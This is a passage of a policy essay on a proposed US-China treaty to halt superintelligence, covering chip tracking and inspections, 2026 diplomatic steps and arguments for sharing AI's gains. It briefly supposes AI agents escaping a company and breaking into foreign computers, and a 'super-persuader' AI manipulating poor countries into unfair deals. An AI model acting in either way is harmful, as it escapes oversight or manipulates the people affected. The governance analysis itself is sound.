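The treaty's unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia product. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of them could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The process would go roughly as follows:

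1. Owners report their clusters to their government. Officials compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records and look for unexplained electricity use, while foreign intelligence agencies search for anything a government has hidden.
2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country moves its clusters into declared facilities. Large data centers can stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger center and use them remotely, but they still own them.
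3. Monitors follow each new chip from the factory to the data center. They have few places to watch, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

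Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would let a data center serve customers but make it nearly useless for training. Chips might one day report their own use securely, but the proposal allows two to five years to develop that technology. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and any chips they couldn't check would have to be switched off.

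It is much harder to verify that a finished model isn't doing forbidden work, such as AI research, than to verify that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much. But they warned that if governments waited until AI could do much of the work of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls on use that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

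### Who decides, and what happens to cheats

The Executive Council would at first have only the United States and China as members, and it would act only when all its members agreed. Unanimity would be required even to order a challenge inspection, which gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Baruch tried to rule out this kind of veto in 1946.

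To make up for this, the draft would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, with their own spies and satellites, and have members offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centers. The member should try sanctions and diplomacy first if there was time. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured response, and the council would review it afterwards.

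These rules would apply to countries that never joined and to those that left. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The threat of force might work against a small country. The proposal cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is hard to believe that either China or the United States would accept the bombing of its data centers because a treaty required it to. An agreement between them would last only as long as both preferred a mutual halt to a race, and inspections would mainly reassure each country that the other still wanted the halt.

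### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a worldwide limit. The world would lose whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead.

They also concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor data centers and keep track of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if the alternative to the treaty is an unregulated race, but less convincing if it is ordinary regulation of AI companies, which could also limit their owners' power without tracking individual scientists. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control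 by several countries, but the top council would initially consist of two governments.

The United States would keep part of its lead, because American firms could continue to run their existing models and would still have most of the world's chips to run them on. But China would also gain. The draft gives sales of AI chips between members a "presumption of approval", while today the United States restricts what China can buy. The United States could still refuse to sell, but it would find refusal harder to justify. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States could block them.

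This treaty would change who gets what, even though MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep survival separate from everything else. China would have an equal vote and a better claim to buy chips. Other countries would get no vote on amendments, which the council could adopt alone. They could buy and use monitored chips, and the proposal suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure if they need persuading to join. It has no formula for dividing the wealth from AI and includes sharing only as a way to get countries to join.

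### Waiting until the danger is clearer

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which crossing a computing threshold would automatically trigger audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A pause could follow only if national AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

That should be easier to accept for a government that thinks the danger is small. It would pay for some audits and give up little else unless the auditors found something alarming. But governments would have to agree on what counts as alarming.

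Tests of AI systems are not yet good enough to settle this. Small changes to a question's wording can change a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a model without some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well on a test isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about viruses perfectly and still be unable to help a novice make one. Righetti suggests tests that would be harder to dismiss, such as a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

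Two other researchers, Miotti and Wasil, would make developers prove that their models are safe. Most results are likely to be ambiguous, and under this rule an ambiguous result would stop a company that could have continued if inspectors had to prove danger. A conditional treaty that puts the burden of proof on developers might therefore be nearly as strict as MIRI's.

Waiting also makes a halt harder to carry out. Once a dangerous model exists, somebody may steal or copy it, and governments would then have to control its use everywhere. A pause would also be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. A conditional treaty would therefore need much of the same tracking as a halt, even before anyone had demonstrated the danger. Governments that disagreed about whether to halt could still agree to count chips.

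They would also have to pick a threshold at which regulation starts. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. A high threshold would affect only a few companies, which makes it easier to accept, but it would become outdated sooner as training methods improved.

### How many countries have to agree

A halt has to apply everywhere, but most countries don't have to help design it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China could therefore begin on their own, but they would have limited time to persuade or force other countries to comply.

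They would need help from the countries that supply the chip industry, above all Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which makes much of the specialized memory. Taiwan's participation is complicated because China doesn't recognize it as a state. The proposal would copy the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If these countries joined, a handful of governments could control nearly all new chips.

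This might not remain true for long. Researchers are improving training methods so quickly that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today (nobody knows the real figure) and its builder is willing to train it for 100 days. At the chip speeds and prices in the MIRI proposal, the requirements would fall as follows. The last column applies the proposal's judgments about how easily governments could find a data center of each size.

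| Years of further progress | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117,000 | $3.7 billion | Easy |
| 2 | 13,000 | $410 million | Probably fairly easy |
| 4 | 1,400 | $45 million | Unclear |
| 6 | 160 | $5 million | Unclear or difficult |
| 8 | 18 | $560,000 | Difficult |

At the start, only a large company or a government could afford the attempt, and satellites would probably spot the building. Four years later, a university might manage it. After eight years, it would take barely more than the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. By then, a limit would require either the cooperation or the surveillance of nearly all of humanity.

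The research ban is supposed to prevent this. If it halved the pace of progress, so that the computing needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3, each row of the table would take twice as long to arrive. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the faster rate. Another discovery of that size could move the world down a row at once.

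The table also matters to the argument over how to divide the gains. As long as frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, most countries can't threaten to build it, so the leading powers have little practical reason to pay them to join. As the cost falls, more countries can do damage by staying out, and the leading powers have more reason to pay them.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

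Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign their treaty soon. They sketch a possible route to it in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders jointly rule out some uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, tell each other in confidence about their most consequential systems and where their data centers are, and give notice of large training runs.
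3. They negotiate the limits and test the inspections.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

By December 2026 the two governments had taken a few steps in the first two stages. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still refers to a dialogue on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff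 the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A channel like this could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and started breaking into Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the break-ins as an attack by the US government, though the channel would not make the escape less likely.

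US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the next step would be for the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This step didn't include a commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

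Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement resembles the shared promises in the first stage, and it extends the two countries' 2024 understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a foreign observer cannot tell whether an officer considered a target carefully or just clicked "approve".

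The American government has also ruled out going much further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control", by which he presumably meant something like a council with the power to close an American data center. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

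On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't oblige them to do it, and a year is much less time than the pandemic talks took.

Companies have accepted some more specific duties. On 29 September, they and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These are the firmest deadlines of the year, and outsiders will at least be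 able to see whether the companies hire auditors. The value of the audits will depend on the standards and on what happens to a company that fails.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that a working limit on AI would most need, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

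Anthropic is the only one of these companies to have announced a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but smaller-scale research would continue. OpenAI published a statement about shared limits on superintelligence the same day, though such limits depend on other developers accepting them.

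The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The small effect is unsurprising, since the company's research continues and its rivals are still training. The delay may be worth more as a demonstration that a leading company can slow down without collapsing, but it adds far less time than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

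| Step | How firm it is | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed, but with no limits on AI | Whether the two sides meet |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines | Whether companies hire auditors on time |
| Paris Call | A declaration without deadlines | Whether signatories allow outside tests |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Very little |
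| Guterres's call | A request to governments | Whether a framework exists by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's delay | The company's own decision | Whether it starts training before January |

None of these steps binds anyone to a limit on AI capabilities, and no government has to let foreign inspectors count its chips. The reported terms don't divide the gains either. The American and Chinese announcements both mention the "benefits" of AI, but only as a topic for discussion.

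Countries are sharing some of the benefits elsewhere as they compete for allies. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese commentators quoted in the article think this success is one reason Washington wanted to talk about AI.

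## Who is owed a share, and why

Governments that share AI to gain allies will give most to partners with something to offer in return. A person in a poor country with no chips and no seat at the talks has little to trade, so any share they get will depend on whether the people who hold the gains think they owe it. Philosophers have given several reasons why they might owe it.

### Payment for a shared danger

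Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she bears the danger along with everyone else, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a "commensurate portion" of the benefits if things go well. This danger is a risk externality, meaning that someone else's activity imposes it on her, although she neither chose it nor profits from it. They suggest a general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider paying people for being put at risk, especially when nobody could pay them after the harm.

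*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that states must provide redress when AI violates people's right to life, but concedes that this may be moot in the extreme case, where a superintelligence ends humanity. Compensation for that risk has to come either beforehand or out of the gains if AI development goes well.

Most of the people at risk from AI also could not prevent the harm themselves. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that users, bystanders and nearly every sector of the economy were vulnerable, but for most risks they gave the main responsibility to AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers. Aviation and medicine have the same gap between those at risk and those responsible, but strict standards and liability law narrow it.

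How much would the girl be owed? Suppose the rest of her life is worth V to her without superintelligence, and that a launch kills everyone with probability p. If she survives, she gets a benefit B. The launch leaves her no worse off on average if

(1 − p)(V + B) ≥ V, or B ≥ pV / (1 − p).

If every life is worth the $10 million in Jones's model, developers would owe the following amounts to eight billion survivors:

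| Risk of extinction | Owed to each survivor | Total, as a multiple of world output in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101,000 | 10 |
| 5% | $526,000 | 52 |
| 10% | $1.1 million | 110 |
| 50% | $10 million | 990 |

No company could pay this today, but a successful superintelligence might make it affordable. Some of the payment could come as medicine or longer life. The calculation understates what developers would owe in one way, because people usually want more than ten times as much money to accept ten times the risk once the risk is large.

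The argument doesn't clearly support equal shares. Everyone alive faces the same chance of dying in an extinction, so payment in proportion to that chance would be equal. But a girl with 65 years ahead of her would lose more than a man with ten, and might claim over six times as much. Economists usually base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks, so poor people would get less for the same risk because they have less to spend. The argument best supports a minimum payment that leaves each person no worse off, but it doesn't determine who should get the gains that remain after developers have paid it.

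The minimum also depends on what developers do. If they cut the risk to 0.1%, they owe each survivor about $10,000. If a treaty stops anyone from building superintelligence, nobody imposes that risk, so nobody owes compensation for it.

### Whether a share can replace consent

Even if the girl receives a generous share, she can still complain that nobody asked her. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives its models might endanger.

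Requiring every person's consent would not work, because anyone could veto a project and most large projects would stop. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be a great improvement, but American voters can't consent for a child in Azerbaijan.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a middle position: everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a strict right never to be put at risk would make society impossible, since driving through a town slightly endangers everyone in it. But he also rejects the usual practice of adding up everyone's gains and losses. A polluting factory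 may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbors bear all the health risk and get little of the money.

Driving can meet this standard because most people who bear the risk also use the roads. Racing to superintelligence does not currently meet it, because a few companies and governments choose the risk for everyone and nobody has promised the girl anything. A guaranteed share would make the system work more to her advantage, but it would not excuse recklessness, and a fair system would presumably also give her some protection from reckless developers.

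People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might prevent other catastrophes. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

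### Why the first fraction matters most

Bostrom and colleagues have a second argument for sharing, which doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. If superintelligence makes the world extremely rich, a tiny fraction of the wealth could give everybody a good life. Whether the rich gave anything at all would then matter more than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

In their example, everyone on Earth receives $40,000 a year, and the whole scheme costs 5% of world output. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the payments come to

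7.6 billion × $40,000 ≈ $304 trillion a year.

If that is 5% of output, total output must be about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level AI the economy might double every year or even every month, in which case six doublings would take six years or six months.

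Even a smaller fraction would help the world's poorest people a great deal. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, or roughly $1,100 a year. In 2017, 0.1% of world output would have given each of them about $100. In the $6 quadrillion economy, the same share would give each of them $7,500 a year, nearly seven times that $1,100 threshold.

However, the $40,000 income would not always cover the debt for risk. At the values in the table above, it would take 13 years of this income to make up for a 5% risk of extinction, 28 years for a 10% risk and 250 years for a 50% risk. If the developers had gambled recklessly, even an income that seems extraordinarily generous could be less than fair payment.

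Bostrom and colleagues call the willingness to give this small fraction "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They apply the idea to any goal that people oppose only because of its cost. For instance, a government that cares only slightly about animals might permit factory farming while the country is poor, but ban it once the country is so rich that a ban costs almost nothing.

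The argument is convincing about food, housing and medicine. It is weaker about things that more wealth can't duplicate, such as first place among the great powers. It also depends on someone with wealth caring at least a little about others. If one person controls everything and cares only about themselves, nobody else benefits. Bostrom and colleagues note that a future shaped by many people with different values would be one way to avoid this, since a few generous people might be enough.

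### Five reasons to share technology with everyone

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue more broadly in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, even if it puts nobody at risk. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. The seat belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

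They offer five arguments and admit limits to each:

1. **Human rights.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone may share in the benefits of science. If AI becomes the best practical way to provide health care or education, people who lack them have a claim on it. But AI isn't yet necessary for most basic rights, states traditionally have the first duty to provide them, and the claim ends once people's needs are met.
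2. **Doing good at little cost.** People who can do something extraordinarily good at a small cost to themselves ought to do it. AI is very expensive to build, which makes this less obvious. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gain, though some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.
3. **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Wider access to technology could make life chances fairer. Many people agree that the difference is unfair, however, without agreeing that they have a duty to correct it.
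4. **Shared knowledge.** AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics, on data from the public, and on the work of miners, teachers and taxpayers around the world. It is harder to say what a small child or the inhabitants of a remote island have contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so the practical way to repay the contributors is to share with everyone.
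5. **The world economy.** International rules on trade and property shape people's lives without their consent and help to keep some of them poor. Those who profit from the rules should help to put this right. The main duty may fall on rich states, though, and philosophers disagree about how much equality justice requires between countries.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think any one of these settles the matter. Their case is that very different moral starting points all lead to the conclusion that everyone is owed something significant. That is a good reason for confidence in the conclusion, but the starting points lead to different divisions:

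| Reason for sharing | Who would have the largest claim | When the claim would end |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed risk | People with the most to lose | After fair payment |
| Human rights | People whose basic needs are unmet | When those needs are met |
| Doing good at little cost | People whom help would benefit most | No fixed end |
| Luck of birth | People born with the worst prospects | When birthplace no longer limits their lives |
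| Shared knowledge | People who contributed most | No fixed end |
| The world economy | People whom unjust rules have harmed | When the injustice is repaired |

A software engineer in California would get almost nothing extra under the human rights argument, but might get more than most people under the shared knowledge argument. Two governments could therefore agree that the whole world is owed a share and still disagree widely about how to divide the gains.

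Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention imposed risk only as a further argument that others might develop. It may be the most useful argument in negotiations over dangerous AI, because people need to accept the least to be persuaded by it. Even someone who thinks nobody owes help to strangers can accept that a person who endangers strangers owes them something.

### Inventors, investors and citizens

The people who build AI have claims too. The Universal Declaration protects the "moral and material interests" of those who create science in the same article that gives everyone a share in it. Someone who spends years on an invention has also done more to produce it than someone who has never heard of it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others, but they reject a right to keep all the benefits. In their view, it is hard to explain how one person's work could oblige everyone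 else to stay away from the result, especially when many others helped make it possible.

Independent invention weakens the claim further. In 1723 Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated forceps he had devised himself, similar to the Chamberlens'. If rivals would build the same AI six months later, the first company has arguably given the world access six months sooner, which may be worth a fortune but is much less than the whole value of AI.

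Investors have a different claim, because they put up money when the outcome was uncertain, under laws that promised them the profits. A government that changed the rules afterwards would be breaking that promise. But the usual defense of large profits, that investors also bear the losses, is only partly true of AI companies. Their shareholders can lose the money they invested, but in a catastrophe everyone else would lose their lives too. Investors can get a fair return on the money they risked even if the other people who were at risk are also paid.

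Incentives matter when dividing the gains, even if nobody deserves a share. If companies expect governments to take most of the gains from a new drug, they will develop fewer drugs. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that their own principle has this problem, since making innovators pay for the dangers they create without rewarding them for the benefits they spread to others could leave worse incentives than doing neither.

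Requiring companies to share their gains could weaken their incentive to develop AI. This objection is much stronger for safety research and for safe, useful applications such as medicines than for superintelligence, where a smaller prize could be an advantage because it gives companies less reason to rush. A sensible policy would therefore take more from the winner of a race to superintelligence than from a company that uses existing AI to cure malaria.

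Governments may also say that their own citizens come first. On one common view of human rights, each state is mainly responsible for the people within its borders. American taxpayers, for example, could reasonably object if their government funded clinics abroad while Americans had none. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state can't or won't meet its people's needs, the duty passes to others who can.

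In a very rich world, though, a country could put its citizens first and still have plenty left for others. Suppose a single country of 350 million people owned the entire $6 quadrillion economy. It could spend 5% on the worldwide income and still have about $16 million a year for each citizen. A duty to its own citizens might justify keeping far more for them, but it is hard to see how it could justify giving everyone else nothing.

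### Shares of wealth and shares of control

Most of these arguments are about wealth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to help govern it, although they think people probably have both. A villager who received $40,000 a year from a foreign government would be far better off than today, but would have good reason to obey that government if it could stop the payments at any time.

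Control is also harder to share than wealth. The economy can grow until everyone is rich, but if one country gets a larger share of the votes on how a superintelligence behaves, others must get a smaller one. The argument from abundance is therefore little help in deciding who should cast those votes. It applies better to control over one's own life, which everybody can have at once. A government could guarantee people that control through rights it cannot take away, even if they had no say over frontier AI.

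AI could undermine consent, one of the usual ways of sharing control. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If a company used such a system to persuade poor countries to accept a tiny share, their agreement would not show that the share was fair. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the weaker side had a capable AI adviser of its own.

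Equal voting could fail as well. If AI systems gain the right to vote, somebody could copy one a billion times, and the copies might all vote the same way. Society would then have to deny some of them the vote, restrict copying, or let whoever could afford the most copies win.

### Asking what everyone would want

The most ambitious proposal for sharing control would build the sharing into the superintelligence itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together.

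In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. A superintelligence would similarly work out what each person alive would want with better information and more time to think, then act where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's proposal would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are rather than simply follow the majority. A strong, clear wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. He also suggested that preventing something should require much less agreement than pushing humanity toward a particular future. The result would be a starting point from which people could choose a different system.

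He had a practical reason for counting everyone. If the programmers used their own values, everyone else would have a motive to fight them for control. He imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who want to advise an atheist American writing a superintelligence. They would like to tell the American to follow the Qur'an, but they know the American would ignore them, just as they would ignore advice to follow American values. Both sides could give and accept advice to include everybody, and then nobody would have to seize the project to avoid being left out.

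Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, adds that people can agree on a method while they disagree about the answer. Two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Agreement is easier before anyone knows the result, because no one yet knows whom it will favor.

Counting everyone equally doesn't remove every motive to fight, however. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objected that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people most able to obstruct the plan. Governments might also resist. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American government that expected to win the race would give up a great deal by accepting an equal division. Chinese people are about 17%, but that share would belong to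 the citizens rather than the government, and if they were better informed they might not want the Communist Party. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether even careful, well-meaning projects would find something to fight over.

People's informed wishes may also fail to converge. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than there is today, because some disputes rest on factual mistakes and hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Where wishes still differ, the AI should leave people alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but they needn't agree on pizza toppings. If people agreed on almost nothing, the AI should shut down safely.

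Leaving people alone works for choices like what pizza to eat, but not for disagreements that somebody has to settle. If half of humanity would want to ban creating conscious AI and the other half would want to permit it, an AI that does nothing in effect permits it. Religious and political disagreements might also persist however much people learn, since people can agree on the facts and still care about different things.

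Bargaining between different values can go badly too. Suppose each person starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator, and everyone negotiates from there. Arbital includes a warning that Yudkowsky added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. If 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

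to the others. That is worse than nothing, so they would hand over the entire future in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky accepts this as a decisive reason not to start from such a lottery.

The opposite danger is that a majority agrees on something terrible, such as a right to own and hurt artificial people. Arbital describes a possible safeguard in which the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, could reject the result but not rewrite it. This veto might prevent such an outcome, but it would also give the builders more power than everyone else, and rivals would again have a reason to fight over who counted as a builder.

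## Ways to divide the gains among firms and states

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a government could share AI with another country into three groups: resources for developing AI, such as chips; access to finished systems, such as a chatbot; and money. These options help different people and carry different risks.

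### What there is to share

Development resources include computing power, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods. A country with these resources can build AI for its own needs, such as AI that works in local languages, which leading models handle less well than English. The country's own AI developers usually gain first, and they may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

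Governments could pool computing power, as European countries pool equipment at the physics laboratory CERN. They could also subsidize cloud computing, which lets developers rent chips over the internet. Renting is more flexible because the provider can raise or withdraw the allowance. Public programs of this kind already exist, but mostly in rich countries.

Access to finished systems can mean apps, interfaces that let outside software use a model, or models that anyone can download. People in most countries can already use the leading chatbots, but even a free account requires an internet connection. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study found that just 12% of the region's rural residents had internet access.

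Money could reach people as cash, as shares in AI companies or through a global development fund. It is the most direct way to help the poor, who may need health care or housing more than a chatbot. A public data trust would combine money with development resources by licensing data to AI developers and collecting a percentage of their revenue. This would suit people who think AI companies owe something to everyone whose writing they used.

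| What the giver shares | Who gains first | Whether the giver can take it back | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Local developers | Not easily | A new place to train dangerous models |
| Cloud computing | Local developers | Yes | The same, but the provider can watch for it |
| Supervised use of a model | Users | Yes | Misuse that the provider fails to notice |
| Downloadable models | Users and developers | No | Users can strip out the safeguards |
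| Money | Whoever receives it | Not once they have spent it | Small, unless they buy chips |

Dennis and colleagues discuss five difficulties with sharing. The worst for a treaty on existential risk is that sharing resources and access can spread the danger that the treaty rewards countries for avoiding. This danger can also grow after the resources are shared, as better training methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. A donated data center that is too small to train such a model in 2026 could be large enough by 2030. Sharing might also bring new competitors into the race.

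As a precaution, a government can keep the chips or the model at home and let other countries use them remotely, so that it can cut off dangerous users. But it could also cut off a country that votes against it at the UN, and a country that had rebuilt its hospitals around American AI would have a great deal to lose. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion as a separate difficulty. It is hard to avoid because the safeguard depends on the government's power to cut off access.

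Leading states may also refuse to share what gives them their advantage, as the United States already does with advanced chips. The parties' interests may conflict too much for any scheme to work. Or sharing may be unnecessary, because companies will sell AI cheaply everywhere anyway. This is plausible for access to chatbots but much less so for profits, because buying a subscription doesn't give customers a share of them.

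Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk gifts, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for poor countries, while governments discuss anything more ambitious. These gifts would do a lot of good, but they would not divide the large gains that a successful superintelligence might bring, which would at first belong to a company.

### Pledges by companies

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, who also proposed Chips for Peace, and several colleagues suggested the Windfall Clause, a legally binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. It makes sense to sign before any company has such profits, because each then thinks it is unlikely to have to pay much. The promise therefore costs a company little, and the company gains some goodwill from governments, the public and its own staff.

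The payments would work like income tax brackets. Suppose a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything more. Take world output as a round $100 trillion. A company with profits of $2 trillion would then owe

0% × $100 billion + 1% × $900 billion + 20% × $1 trillion = $209 billion.

| Annual profits | Payment | Share of profits | Payment per person worldwide |
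|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% | $0.50 |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% | $26 |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% | $851 |

With these brackets, the payment depends on how concentrated the profits are. One company that earned $9 trillion would owe about $1.6 trillion. Ten companies that earned $900 billion each would together owe only $80 billion on the same total profit. The clause therefore insures the world against one company getting far ahead of the rest, but it would do little if several companies became very rich at the same time.

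Profit is also an awkward measure, because a company that spends all its income on research can control a very powerful technology for years while reporting little profit. The brackets determine only how much the company pays. In principle the money is for humanity, but somebody has to choose between, say, malaria drugs and cash, and the signatories would need to agree on who that is before the money arrives.

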